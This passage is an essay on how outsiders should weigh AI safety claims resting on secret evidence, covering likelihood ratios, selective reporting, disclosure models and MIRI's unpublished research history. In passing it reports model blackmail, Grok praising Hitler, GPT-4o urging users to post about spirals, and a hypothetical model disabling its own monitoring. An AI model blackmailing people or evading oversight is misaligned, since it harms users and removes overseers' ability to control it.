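An employee of SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation that had produced some of the disputed research, wrote in a comment that outsiders could not make sense of the field without recognising that its researchers had been convinced partly by things they could not share. The employee also admitted the main drawback of relying on such evidence, which is that someone who misreads an example too dangerous to share is still wrong.

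A reply in the thread proposed that an organisation that wants laws passed on the basis of secret information should be "absolutely above reproach" in its "reasoning and evidence and funding and bias". Under this standard, the organisation should make its published reasoning very easy to follow and say what would prove it wrong. It should also invite trusted people who disagree with it to work on joint studies, and pay them for their time. Before recommending any policy, it should explain its full view of the risk, including what evidence would show that language models add nothing to that risk.

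Under this standard, an organisation can still rely on secret evidence, but it should make up for what outsiders can't check by being unusually open about everything else, including funding. 1a3orn had noted that Open Philanthropy, a large funder of work on AI risk, paid for almost all of the research that the post criticised. A commenter pointed out that the same funder had also supported research reaching the opposite conclusion, a fact that an organisation trying to meet the standard would want to publicise.

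Someone answered that governments often make security laws this way. Laws about spying and nuclear secrets depend on what intelligence agencies know and cannot publish. This is the strongest reply, but another participant cited the claim that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction as an example of secret information that appears when powerful people need it. An intelligence agency also usually has to show at least some of its evidence to officials or legislators who did not collect it, whereas a company or research group can ask for a law without showing its evidence to anyone.

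Another defence is that waiting for public proof could take too long. One commenter thought even flawed studies justified temporary rules while researchers did better studies. A sceptic replied that regulators are cautious and rules tend to become stricter over time, so a temporary rule based on weak evidence was likely to become permanent. How good the evidence must be therefore depends partly on whether legislators can be trusted to repeal a law if the evidence turns out to be wrong.

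### A moving target

Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work with AI. Their critics tell them that this will help destroy the world. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025), the three replied that they wanted to engage with these critics but that "there is no standard argument to respond to", and no single text that unites people who worry about AI safety.

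Chalmers and Goertzel had made similar complaints. All three complaints were about the number and variety of published arguments, not secrecy, but secrecy can affect a critic in much the same way. If a critic refutes one version of the argument, a defender can always say that the real case is in another essay or in a private document.

Barnett and his co-founders granted that *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which Yudkowsky and Soares published in 2025 with an online appendix, came closer than anything else to a canonical case. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that training does not reliably give an AI the goals its designers intend. They compare it to evolution, which selected humans for passing on their genes but produced humans who love ice cream. An AI could likewise end up with strange goals that nobody could have predicted, and a sufficiently powerful one would kill everyone as a side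 effect of pursuing them.

Barnett and colleagues had a text to work from, so they could attack particular steps. They argued that evolution is a poor comparison because natural selection can change only the genome, which contains nothing that an animal learns during its life. Gradient descent, the standard method of training neural networks, adjusts every part of the network directly. They thought gradient descent was more like human learning, where the results are fairly predictable. For example, children who grow up in a society that condemns lending money at interest will usually condemn it too.

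In the appendix, Yudkowsky and Soares list six kinds of AI behaviour as signs of alien motives. These include blackmail by one of Anthropic's models and praise for Hitler by Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, which also called itself "MechaHitler". Barnett and colleagues also replied to this list, arguing that the behaviours are bad but thoroughly human, since Hitler was human.

Readers could then join in on either side. S.K., a LessWrong user, thought the book's argument was easy to state in a few phrases and summarised it chapter by chapter. According to this summary, an AI's goals depend on what its training happened to reward, those goals are hard to predict and unlikely to favour human flourishing, and the AI would win in a conflict. S.K. called Yudkowsky's fondness for metaphor an unfortunate quirk that made the arguments look weaker than they were. The reply cited OpenAI's GPT-4o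 as an example of non-human behaviour, because it had developed a persona obsessed with spirals and told users to post messages about it online.

The book and its appendix answer the complaint that no text exists well, but they do less to answer the charge in the essay's title. Barnett and colleagues said that a theory which makes predictions only about future superintelligent systems is in practice unfalsifiable, and they accused Yudkowsky and Soares of explaining every new development after the fact. One reader of the essay responded that some dangers may not appear until systems are very capable, and that a logical argument for expecting them is still an argument. This is a serious disagreement about what kind of evidence should count, but it would remain even if nobody had any secrets, because both sides can see the same material.

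The exchange also shows a limit to the objection about interests. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu have a business that depends on people not accepting the case for AI doom, but that alone doesn't disqualify their essay, because readers can check its reasoning about evolution.

### True claims that outsiders cannot check

The main weakness of refusing to count unpublished reasons is that a claim can be true and well supported even if outsiders cannot check it. For example, the US National Security Agency probably knew about differential cryptanalysis, a powerful method for breaking ciphers, years before academics published it. An academic who disagreed with the agency in those years about how to make a cipher secure, and ignored its hints of secret reasons, would have been following a sensible rule but could easily have been wrong.

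In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, a LessWrong discussion about Open Philanthropy, one person recalls a confidential talk in 2018. The hosts, who were close to the funder, wanted to take seriously the possibility that advanced AI would arrive soon. They insisted on secrecy because they feared that saying so openly would draw others into AI without persuading them that it was dangerous. Anyone who dismissed that possibility because its supporters wouldn't explain themselves in public would have been badly prepared for the next eight years. The recollection doesn't give the hosts' reasons, though, so they may have been right partly by luck.

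A strict rule against counting unpublished reasons would also exclude warnings. If an engineer said that an unreleased model had tried to switch off its own monitoring, and that her employer wouldn't let her share the logs, the rule would require her listeners to be no more worried than before. Few people would react like that, and even these critics don't go that far. 1a3orn allowed Anthropic's statements a little weight, and Kapoor and Narayanan learned something from Google's experiment. The rule works better for debates, where it stops people from winning with evidence their opponents can't examine. Someone deciding what to believe, or whether to fund or regulate a technology, can't ignore the engineer's warning just because she would lose a debate.

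## How much an outsider should discount a claim that cannot be checked

Unlike a debater, who can leave secret research out of the argument, a donor has to decide whether to fund it. The pseudonymous writer Larks, who reviewed alignment charities each year for donors, faced this problem in December 2018, a month after MIRI announced its nondisclosure policy. Larks read what each organisation had produced that year and compared it with the budget. MIRI planned to spend about $4.8 million in 2019 but had published almost nothing in 2018. Larks had admired MIRI's earlier research and found the situation "very awkward to deal with".

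### The donor's dilemma

Larks thought it dangerous both to fund secret research and to refuse to fund it. Donors who give money to anyone who says "trust me, it's very important and has to be secret" will end up supporting charlatans. But refusing gives researchers a financial reason to reveal hazardous ideas, and takes funding away from those careful enough to keep them secret.

Larks considered three ways donors could support research they were not allowed to see. They could fund people of impeccable morals whose moral code they understood, but Larks did not think the staff of MIRI, or of many other organisations, met that standard. A few large donors could read the secret research and vouch for it to everyone else. Larks noted that if MIRI had such an arrangement, it had not disclosed it. Or donors could hope that employees would leak evidence of wrongdoing but not the dangerous ideas.

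Larks listed other explanations for an organisation's silence: it may have failed to produce anything publishable, its staff may enjoy fooling themselves into thinking they have exciting secrets, or they may be doing something bad and not want to get caught. The 2019 review repeated the list and added that MIRI's researchers seemed intelligent, so they probably at least believed their work was important. But Larks wrote that history has many examples of talented, reclusive teams who spent years on something pointless.

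Ben Pace had called the policy a very bad way to build a field, but he defended MIRI against this list. He pointed out that MIRI had been slow to publish even when it certainly had something, taking almost six months to decide whether to release logical induction. He believed Soares's claim to have solved a problem on MIRI's agenda, although the solution was still unpublished. A prestigious philosophy journal had by then accepted some of MIRI's work on decision theory. Pace was also reassured that MIRI had described its progress as slower than expected, since a group trying to fool its donors would more likely have said that everything was going well. Larks gave this admission little weight, arguing that such self-reports mostly reflect how optimistic or "salesy" an organisation is.

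Pace's point about logical induction is a good reply to the first item on Larks's list, but a limited one. Suppose a donor thinks it equally likely that a secretive group has good results or none. If a group with good results would stay silent only 10 per cent of the time, and a group with none 90 per cent, silence should cut the donor's confidence from 50 to 10 per cent. If the donor learns that this group would stay silent 80 per cent of the time even with good results, confidence should instead fall only from 50 to 47 per cent. A record of caution can therefore remove nearly all of the penalty for silence, but silence counts in the group's favour only if groups with good results are more likely to stay silent than groups without them. The precedent also covers only a six-month delay, after which MIRI published.

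Pace's other reasons for confidence came from things he could read. He had found MIRI's general worldview sensible for years, and a recent series of posts had made its technical research make sense to him for the first time. Commenters recalled that Open Philanthropy had thought poorly of MIRI's work before logical induction and made a substantial donation after it. If they remembered correctly, one published result persuaded that funder more than assurances had. For this reason, Pace wanted MIRI to write up a few clear results in the coming years.

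A researcher whom MIRI funded suggested another approach, judging an organisation on its public output without disqualifying it for also having private output. Donors already treat overheads this way. They would rather not pay for them, but they still consider a charity with high overheads and excellent results a good one. This works as long as there is enough public output to judge, and in 2018 there was very little.

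### Putting a number on an insider's word

Each item on Larks's list is a way that insiders could come to say they have hidden support for a claim that is wrong. The more likely these are, the less weight an outsider should give to insiders saying so. The standard measure of that weight is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. An outsider multiplies their earlier odds on the claim by this ratio to get the new odds.

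Suppose a critic gives an insider's claim about alignment a probability of 0.2, or odds of 1 to 4. The insider then says that unpublished work supports the claim. Suppose also that insiders would say this with probability 0.8 if they were right and 0.4 if they were wrong, since they might have misread their data, be deceiving themselves, or be bluffing. The likelihood ratio is 0.8 divided by 0.4, or 2, which raises the odds to 2 to 4 and the probability to about 0.33.

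These numbers are invented, but the calculation shows where people disagree. Someone who refuses to count unpublished reasons treats the ratio as 1, as if insiders were equally ready to make the appeal whether they were right or wrong. Someone who fully trusts insiders treats the 0.4, the chance that they would make the appeal if mistaken, as close to zero. If the critic puts that chance at 10 per cent, the ratio is 8 and the claim's probability rises from 0.2 to 0.67. If the critic puts it at 60 per cent, the probability rises only to 0.25. People who argue about an organisation's honesty, competence and incentives are disagreeing about how likely its insiders are to make the appeal when they are wrong.

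The critic's starting point matters just as much. With a likelihood ratio of 2, a critic who began at 0.6 should move to 0.75, while one who began at 0.02 should move to about 0.04. Two people can give the insider's word the same weight and still disagree about whether the claim is probably true, so an insider may be wrong to complain that a doubtful critic has ignored their assurance.

If hearing that unpublished support exists should raise a critic's estimate of a claim, then not hearing it should lower the estimate. On the numbers above, if an insider had every opportunity to mention unpublished support and did not, the critic's estimate should fall from 0.2 to about 0.08. A critic who raises their estimate when insiders mention such support, but never lowers it when they don't, will drift towards whatever insiders believe.

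### One success out of how many

The assurance "we have a result" has a further weakness when the result is an experiment, because a company may run many tests and mention only the one that worked. This selective disclosure can mislead even when the reported test was run honestly and competently.

Scientists often count a test as a success if a result at least that good would occur by chance only 5 per cent of the time when there is no real effect. Suppose a company's training method does nothing to reduce deception, and its staff run 20 independent tests of it at this standard. The chance that all 20 find no effect is 0.95 to the power of 20, or about 0.36. So there is a 64 per cent chance that at least one test succeeds and the company can truthfully say it has a result.

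If the method works, the chance of at least one success is at most 100 per cent, so the likelihood ratio for "we have a result" is at most 1 divided by 0.64, or about 1.6. If the company had announced a single test in advance and then reported a success, the ratio could have been as high as 1 divided by 0.05, or 20. The table shows how the probability of a claim changes from a starting value of 0.2, assuming the best case for the company in every row.

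| Tests run, with only a success reported | Chance of a success if the method does nothing | Highest possible likelihood ratio | Highest resulting probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 20 | 0.83 |
| 5 | 23% | 4.4 | 0.52 |
| 20 | 64% | 1.6 | 0.28 |
| 50 | 92% | 1.1 | 0.21 |

Selective reporting can happen without anyone at the company being dishonest. Twenty teams might each run one test, and only the team with a good result talks about it. Or a single team might try 20 versions of a method and sincerely regard the first 19 as practice. An outsider who hears only about the success can't tell either case from a single planned experiment.

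Knowing the number of tests can even turn a reported success into evidence against the claim. If the method works and each test has an 80 per cent chance of detecting the effect, 20 tests should produce about 16 successes. A working method would almost never produce only one, whereas a useless method would produce one on average. A reader who knows only that one test succeeded has slight support for the method, but learning that there were 20 tests turns that result into something close to a refutation.

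So a critic who can't see the data can still ask how many tests the company ran and whether it chose the reported one beforehand. The answers would reveal little about the method or how the model was trained, so hazard and commercial secrecy are weak reasons for refusing. The calculation assumes that the tests are independent, but tests that put similar questions to the same model tend to succeed or fail together, which makes it less likely that at least one of 20 will succeed by chance than the table suggests. It also assumes that the test measures the kind of deception the critics are worried about.

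### What silence implies

When insiders say nothing about a question they have probably studied, critics often take the silence as an admission, reasoning that a company with good news would have published it. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a model in 1981 that shows when this reasoning is sound.

In a simple economic model, sellers know the quality of their products, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. They can prove the quality for free, can't fake the proof, and want buyers to think as well of the product as possible. If buyers assumed that a silent seller's product was average, at 0.5, every seller above 0.5 would gain by disclosing. The sellers still silent would then average 0.25, so those between 0.25 and 0.5 would gain by disclosing too. The average would keep falling this way until only sellers with the worst possible product stayed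 silent. Economists call this unravelling, and buyers who understand it assume that a silent seller's product is the worst possible.

In this model, buyers should ignore a seller's assurance that the product is excellent if it comes without proof, because every other seller without proof would say the same. The critics who give no weight to unpublished reasons are in effect applying this model to alignment.

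But unravelling requires every seller to be able to disclose, and some insiders can't. Ronald Dye's 1985 variant of the model allows for this by assuming that a share q of holders cannot disclose, whatever the quality of what they hold. The audience can't tell these holders from those who choose not to disclose, so holders with something poor can hide among them.

The value of silence in Dye's variant takes a few lines to work out. Call it s, meaning the average quality of everyone who stays silent. A holder who is able to disclose will do so if their quality is above s and stay silent if it is below. The silent group therefore contains two sets of people:

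- Those who cannot disclose make up a share q of all holders. Their quality is spread over the whole range, so it averages 1/2.
- Those who could disclose but have quality below s make up a share (1 − q)s of all holders. Their quality averages s/2.

The average over both sets has to equal s:

s = [q × 1/2 + (1 − q)s × s/2] ÷ [q + (1 − q)s]

Multiplying out and collecting terms gives (1 − q)s² + 2qs − q = 0. The positive solution of this equation is

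s = √q / (1 + √q)

If half of all holders cannot disclose, silence is worth 0.41, not much below the average of 0.5. If only a tenth cannot, it is worth 0.24. If all of them can disclose (q = 0), the formula gives zero, as Grossman and Milgrom found.

The second figure is easier to picture with 1,000 holders, 100 of whom cannot disclose. Of the other 900, the 24 per cent with the lowest quality, about 216, stay silent by choice. More than two-thirds of the silent group are therefore hiding something poor, and the 100 with a good excuse are judged the same way. With q at 0.5, fewer than a third of the silent group are there by choice, so the excuse is much more believable.

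In an alignment dispute, how much an outsider should discount an organisation's claim depends on what the organisation is withholding. A company may often be unable to publish details of how it trained a model, so leaving them out justifies only a small discount. Few contracts or hazards would prevent it from disclosing how many tests it ran, so leaving out that number justifies a larger one.

The formula also assumes that people who can disclose want to look good and that those who cannot are a random sample. MIRI's case for secrecy challenges both assumptions. A researcher who is afraid of speeding up AI may not care about impressing an audience, and deep insights may be more hazardous than shallow ones. Suppose half of all holders cannot disclose, and their work averages 0.8 instead of 0.5 because the best ideas are the most dangerous. If nothing else in the model changes, a silent holder's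 work has an expected value of 0.61, above the original average of 0.5. A believer in MIRI could reasonably see its silence this way, but would need some other reason to think the withheld work is good, because the 0.8 is an assumption and the silence is not evidence for it.

### How people respond to withheld information

Real audiences seem to be less suspicious of silence than these models imply they should be. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested this with a game. One player, the sender, saw a number from 1 to 5 and could either show it to the other player, the receiver, or stay silent, but could not lie. The receiver then guessed the number. Receivers earned more the closer they came, and senders earned more the higher the receiver guessed. If the players behaved as Grossman and Milgrom's models predict, a receiver who saw no number would guess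 1.

Senders showed their high numbers and withheld their low ones. How much they withheld depended on how they thought receivers would react, and on average they were right about that. Many receivers were not sceptical enough, so some senders gained by saying nothing. These receivers guessed too high when the sender was silent, and their stated beliefs confirmed that they overestimated silent senders' numbers. Jin and colleagues found this mistake when receivers did not get repeated feedback on their guesses.

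That condition matters for alignment because outsiders seldom get such feedback. A receiver in the game could in principle learn from dozens of rounds within an hour, while a donor or critic may wait years to learn what an organisation was holding back, and often never finds out. An article on VoxEU about voluntary disclosure concluded that policymakers should help customers "to understand the sound of silence". The game is much simpler than a dispute about AI, though, because every sender was free to disclose, so receivers did not have to consider innocent explanations for silence.

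Secrecy can also make people rate information more highly. *The Secrecy Heuristic* (Travers, Van Boven and Judd, 2013) reports three experiments on how Americans judge information about foreign policy. In the first, 97 people recruited online acted as State Department advisers and said whether the United States should support various foreign politicians. They read one good thing and one bad thing about each politician. Some were told that the bad information was classified and the good information public, and others were told the reverse. According to a press account, *how secrecy can distort data* (2013), support averaged 2.53 on a five-point scale when the bad information was secret and 3.01 when the good information was secret.

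In the second experiment, 56 students read two real policy papers from the 1990s about a sale of military aircraft, one from the State Department and one from the National Security Council. The researchers told each student that one of the papers had once been classified. Students who thought the Security Council paper had been classified rated its quality at 8 out of 11 on average, while those who thought it had always been public rated it at 6.89. *Do Intel Analysts Believe Info Is Good Just Because It's Secret?* (Richey, 2013) reported a smaller gap over both papers, with averages of 7.46 for secret and 6.93 for public.

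The third experiment is the closest to an appeal to unpublished reasons because it asked about decisions as well as documents. The researchers described it in a New York Times essay, *Do You Wanna Know a Secret?* Participants read a 1978 Security Council memo about selling fighter jets to Taiwan and learned that the council had used it to make decisions. Those who believed the memo had been secret thought that it was more accurate and useful and that the council had acted more wisely. An AI company that says its policy rests on internal findings may get the same benefit.

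These effects are modest, the samples were small, and the participants could read everything they were judging. Someone who hears only that a secret document exists may react differently. Commenting on Richey's post, Dick Heuer also raised a good objection to calling the effect a bias when he asked for evidence that secret reports are no more accurate than newspaper reports on the same events. If secret reports usually are more accurate, it is sensible to prefer them. Another commenter agreed that the preference can be useful, but only while secrecy is a good sign of reliability, and thought that officials make it a less reliable sign when they classify too much.

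Under its policy of nondisclosure by default, MIRI withheld good, bad and unfinished work alike, so an outsider could learn almost nothing about a result from the fact that it was secret. Secrecy is more informative when an organisation publishes nearly everything and withholds one paper, because that suggests someone thought the paper was unusually important.

Visible gaps in a document can instead make readers more suspicious. Dartmouth (2016) described two experiments by the political scientist Brendan Nyhan and nine of his students, each with about 2,500 participants. The experiments were about the 1996 explosion of TWA Flight 800, which investigators traced to fuel vapour and conspiracy theorists blame on a US Navy missile. Some participants read three documents supporting the official explanation, either complete or with passages apparently blacked out. People who read the complete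 documents believed the conspiracy theory less than people who read none. The blacked-out passages weakened this effect, even though the rest of the text was identical.

Secrecy can raise or lower people's trust in a document. The students in Colorado gave a document extra credit for having been secret once they could read all of it, while Nyhan's participants gave a document less credit when they could see that part of it was missing. Neither group had learned anything about the quality of the evidence from the secrecy itself. A company may therefore lose deserved trust by publishing a heavily redacted safety report, or gain undeserved trust by speaking confidently about internal findings with no visible redactions.

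### Goldman's tests when the evidence is hidden

Rather than rely on instinct, an outsider can return to Goldman's five sources of evidence for choosing between experts. He meant them for novices, such as a legislator listening to a professor and a company engineer disagree. The professor, unlike the legislator, can also judge the engineer by how well she answers questions he already understands. Goldman, following the philosopher Philip Kitcher, calls this calibration. In a dispute, though, the professor may mark her down merely for disagreeing with him.

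An outsider can't check a secret argument, but Goldman thought that a novice could also learn something from how a debate goes. If one expert rebuts everything the other says, and the other never rebuts anything in return, the first probably knows more. Hidden evidence makes this test misleading. If an engineer answers each of a professor's objections with "our internal data show otherwise", the engineer will seem to have a rebuttal every time, and the professor can't respond to any of them. A legislator judging the debate should count only the rebuttals that the professor had a fair chance to answer. Goldman also warned that confidence and quick replies are poor guides, because people can learn to debate smoothly without knowing much.

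**Agreement.** Suppose a second engineer from the same company confirms what the first one said. Goldman used likelihood ratios to show that her agreement adds evidence only if she is more likely to agree when the claim is true than when it is false. If she would repeat her colleague's view either way, her agreement adds nothing, no matter how many others like her also agree. In the earlier example, one assurance with a likelihood ratio of 2 raised the probability of the claim from 0.2 to 0.33. A second, fully independent assurance of the same strength would raise it to 0.5, but one from a colleague who simply repeats what she was told would leave it at 0.33.

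Colleagues can be partly independent even inside a closed organisation, in either of two ways that Goldman described. The second engineer might have run her own experiment, or looked hard for flaws in her colleague's reasoning and found none. An outsider would need to know that she did one of these things. Coady objects in *When experts disagree* that Goldman's principle is not true in general and that his formal proof relies on an illegitimate assumption. One reason to doubt the principle is that people may use good judgement in choosing whom to follow. If capable researchers with other offers keep joining a secretive group after seeing its work, that is some evidence for the work, even if they adopt the group's opinions once they arrive.

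A person's credentials are still fairly good evidence when their result is unpublished, because a doctorate or a good reputation doesn't depend on the disputed result. But credentials show only general competence, which both sides have in most alignment disputes. An appraisal by an outsider who has seen the unpublished material is stronger evidence and justifies a further update.

Outsiders can usually find out who pays an expert without seeing the expert's evidence. Goldman cited a 1999 study of published research on new cancer drugs, which found that 38 per cent of studies sponsored by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 per cent of those sponsored by drug companies.

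Those figures show how much an interest can reduce the value of a report. Suppose the non-profit studies were right about how many drugs deserved an unfavourable verdict, and the companies were testing a similar mix. Then even if the companies never criticised a good drug, they must have avoided an unfavourable conclusion for about 87 per cent of the bad ones. The lack of an unfavourable conclusion in a company study would have a likelihood ratio of at most 1.15, making it very weak evidence that the drug was good. The real ratio may have been higher, since companies may choose to sponsor trials of their more promising drugs. An unfavourable conclusion from a company, however, would have been very informative.

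Goldman thought a bias shared by a whole research community was harder to deal with than an individual's. Researchers who compete with neighbouring fields for money may get used to overstating their evidence to outsiders, and a novice who asks several of them will hear the same exaggeration each time. Alignment researchers depend on a small number of funders and employers, so outsiders have reason to watch for this. Comparing the two sides' interests doesn't help much if everyone on one side shares the same interest.

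**Track record.** Goldman thought that an expert's track record might be the novice's best evidence. To use it, the novice has to know which of the expert's past answers were correct. Goldman argued that this is possible because some answers become obvious with time, even to people who couldn't have worked them out. In 2000, only an astronomer could say whether there would be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but on that day anyone in Santa Fe will be able to see whether it happens. If an expert is repeatedly right about such things, a novice can infer that the expert knows something, without understanding how.

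Even when people keep their reasons secret, an outsider can judge them by their predictions if those can eventually be checked. An insider who won't explain why a safety method will fail can still say which models it will fail on and by when. Vague predictions don't help, because a supporter can count almost any outcome as a success. Picking out a few successes afterwards from a long list of predictions doesn't help either, for the same reason that reporting one success from 20 experiments doesn't.

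Past claims about unpublished work are the most relevant record, if the work was later published. Suppose an organisation has appealed to hidden results ten times, all ten results are now public, and eight of them supported what the organisation said. An outsider then has a reasonable basis for trusting the next appeal, though ten is a small sample. If only five of the ten are public, the outsider also has to consider who chose which five to release.

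## What happened to MIRI's unpublished results

MIRI has cited unpublished work for long enough that outsiders can see how some of it turned out. The best record comes from 2016, when Open Philanthropy was deciding how much money to give the institute. Open Philanthropy found MIRI's research unusually hard to assess because the work rarely fitted an academic subfield and few people were clearly qualified to judge it. It arranged a review of five recent results that MIRI considered particularly noteworthy.

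### The 2016 review

All five results came from MIRI's research on agent foundations, which tries to describe mathematically how an ideal reasoner would think and make decisions. Three were finished papers and one was a rough draft. Open Philanthropy had four technical advisers, Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei (now the head of Anthropic), and two of them read each of these works. Seven computer science professors and a graduate student also wrote reviews.

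The remaining result was logical induction. MIRI had not written it up and had asked Open Philanthropy to keep it confidential, so none of the outside reviewers saw it. MIRI presented it in person to Christiano and Daniel Dewey, Open Philanthropy's programme officer for AI risk, and both reviewed it. Dewey also spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's agenda as a whole.

Most reviewers thought the work was technically nontrivial but unimpressive. The advisers compared the total output to what an intelligent graduate student without a supervisor might produce in one to three years. Open Philanthropy concluded that MIRI had made limited progress and, more tentatively, that its agenda had little potential to reduce risks from AI compared with other research it could fund. Open Philanthropy had considered giving MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years, but gave it $500,000 for one year.

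Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) shows how much opinions of the finished papers varied. One paper described how to get a theorem prover, a program that checks proofs, to reason about its own proofs. Its outside reviewer thought only about 20 people in the world had the background to start such a project. The other two papers, about assigning probabilities to mathematical statements, got much worse reviews. A professor who read "Inductive Coherence" called its authors "smart guys" with "no real computer science sensibilities". One reviewer of "Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays" found gaps in its central proofs, and another thought a competent graduate student could derive its main results in a day or two.

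Before the reviews, MIRI had told Open Philanthropy that reviewers were unlikely to be impressed without much more discussion than they had time for, and that this would probably be true whether or not MIRI had made real progress. In *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent MIRI Papers*, Soares (2016) published the forecasts he had sent in advance. He gave "Inductive Coherence" a 20 per cent chance of a good outside review and "Asymptotic Convergence" 8 per cent. His forecast was less accurate for the theorem-prover paper, which he gave 10 per cent and which got the best review. He had also said he would be quite surprised if reviewers found serious technical flaws. One reviewer did, and Soares agreed that the proof was "a bit lax", while a colleague posted clarifications.

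MIRI made the prediction beforehand, so it could not fairly be accused of inventing an excuse afterwards. But the prediction also implied that bad reviews gave Open Philanthropy almost no evidence about the quality of the work, because reviewers would be about as likely to be unimpressed by good work as by bad (a likelihood ratio of about 1). The theorem-prover paper is evidence against that implication, because a reviewer with the right background recognised strong technical work in it, apparently from the paper alone.

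When MIRI announced the grant in September 2016, Soares replied to the reviews that the two papers on probability had led directly to logical induction. He wrote that MIRI was therefore more confident than the reviewers that the papers were important steps in the right direction, though he agreed that neither was compelling alone. "Inductive Coherence" gave a way to respect logical relationships between statements, so that the probabilities of two statements known to exclude each other never add up to more than 100 per cent. "Asymptotic Convergence" gave a way to learn from how often similar statements had turned out to be true. MIRI found that the simplest ways of doing the two were incompatible, and its attempts to combine them produced logical induction.

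One of Open Philanthropy's advisers had nearly seen this. In an otherwise unenthusiastic review of "Inductive Coherence", the adviser noticed that MIRI was struggling to reconcile two ideas of good reasoning, and could imagine something more exciting coming out of that.

Members of the public who read Soares's reply had to take his word for the new result. Dewey and Christiano had seen the result for Open Philanthropy, which still wanted a written version before deciding whether it was as impressive as MIRI thought.

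### Logical induction

The written version, *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016), came out the same month and set out the theory in full. Mathematicians often judge how likely an unproved statement is, but ordinary probability theory does not allow for this. If the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7, for example, that fact follows logically from every other statement, including 1 + 1 = 2. Probability theory requires you to be at least as sure of a conclusion as of a statement that implies it, so you would have to be as sure of the digit as you are that 1 + 1 = 2, even before calculating it.

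Garrabrant and colleagues treated probabilities as prices in a market. A share in a statement pays a dollar if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 30 cents means a probability of 30 per cent. They required that no trader be able to make unlimited profits while risking only limited losses, if a computer can work out the trader's strategy reasonably fast. Suppose shares in "this digit is a 7" kept selling for 30 cents, for one distant digit of pi after another. If about one in ten of these digits is a 7, a trader who sold one share per digit would collect 30 cents and pay out an average of 10 each time. This endless profit of 20 cents per digit would break the rule, so the price has to settle near 10 cents, even for digits that nobody has calculated.

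They gave an algorithm that meets this requirement, and proved that its probabilities become logically consistent in the limit and that it can learn many mathematical patterns long before it can prove them. The algorithm uses computing power inefficiently, and most of its guarantees concern only what will happen eventually, so they called their account "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". Other researchers have rated it highly as theory, and *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) describes it as the "crown jewel" of the literature on this kind of uncertainty.

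### What changed the funder's mind

In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years. The annual amount, $1.25 million, was two and a half times the earlier grant but less than the annual amount Open Philanthropy had considered and rejected in 2016. The main reason was a machine learning researcher's very positive review of logical induction. Open Philanthropy didn't name the researcher but said that they were interested in AI safety and that the field generally regarded them as outstanding. It had previously found nobody comparable who was as excited about MIRI's technical work. A second reason, unrelated to MIRI's research, was that Open Philanthropy had by then made more grants in AI safety, so it worried less that a large one would look like a strong endorsement.

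A sceptic on an effective altruism forum had bet $1,000 at even odds that Open Philanthropy's next review of MIRI would not be more favourable. The sceptic lost and admitted that MIRI was doing better than expected.

The appeal to logical induction was largely justified by the technical quality of the result. The result existed, MIRI published it almost immediately, and at least one leading researcher thought very highly of it. A critic who had dismissed the whole line of research because of the earlier papers would have missed this result. But the reviewers had not misjudged those papers as they stood, since Soares himself thought neither was compelling alone.

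Open Philanthropy said that most of its advisers' opinions and arguments still left it sceptical of the value of MIRI's research for alignment. But it found a weaker claim more convincing than before, that the research had "a nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely valuable".

Dewey explained his own doubts the same year in *My current thoughts on MIRI's "highly reliable agent design" work*. He had seen logical induction before it was public, so his doubts did not come from a lack of access. He agreed with MIRI that existing theories of ideal reasoning were unsatisfying and that some mistakes in designing an advanced AI could be catastrophic. But he knew of no case in which a complete set of axioms for reasoning had helped anyone predict or fix a problem in a real AI system. He thought it more promising to train AI to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of.

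Dewey gave MIRI's approach about a 20 per cent chance of significantly helping researchers build aligned AI if it matured and they did little other alignment research, and about 10 per cent once he allowed for other research. He considered the confidence of MIRI's researchers an extremely important point in its favour, which significantly raised the lowest probability he was willing to give. He is a rare example of a sceptic who spent 100 hours trying to understand the insiders' view, openly gave their judgement some weight, and still disagreed with them.

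The disagreement was partly about what advanced AI would look like. Open Philanthropy's advisers had agreed that MIRI's research was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within twenty years. Today's most capable systems use deep learning, so the advisers' doubts look stronger now.

### The research MIRI began in 2017

MIRI had already published a successful result when it announced in November 2018 that it would keep most of its work private, because it wanted to move quickly and feared that publishing would speed up AI. Much of that work belonged to a programme it had begun the year before. Soares described the programme's aims but not its technical content. The most ambitious aim was to find an alternative to gradient descent as a foundation for AI, so that people could understand systems and direct them from the start. The team wrote software to test its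 ideas, much of it in Haskell.

Soares called this "blue sky" research and did not promise that it would work, but the team was optimistic. None of them expected the research to die soon, and some hoped it might eventually open ways to attack every basic alignment problem. Soares also used the update to recruit engineers, telling them that several researchers thought the work had a significant chance of improving humanity's odds of survival. Anyone who joined for that reason was relying on the judgement of people who had seen the research and wanted to hire them.

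In May 2019, MIRI's *2018 in review* (2019) attributed the programme's slower-than-hoped progress partly to the usual difficulties of software development, but maintained that it was in line with MIRI's high expectations. That December, MIRI still reported steady progress but said the concrete results had been disappointing. In December 2020, MIRI (2020) published a statement in which Soares wrote that the project had "largely failed". Neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work.

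Soares wasn't sure whether the team had carried out the research badly, the problem was too hard, or the underlying theory was wrong. He added that they had been moving too slowly, given how soon they thought AGI might arrive. Some staff left MIRI, some tried to rescue the programme, and others moved to different projects. MIRI's annual spending had risen from just over $3.75 million in 2018 to just over $7.4 million in 2020, although some of the later increase came from relocating staff during the pandemic.

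Larks had wondered whether MIRI's silence hid a lack of results, self-deception or something worse. The outcome fits honest over-optimism best. MIRI's reports became gloomier over time, and it then announced a failure that outsiders could not have discovered. This is good evidence that MIRI was candid, but it still misjudged its own research, and donors and engineers relied on its mistaken optimism in 2018.

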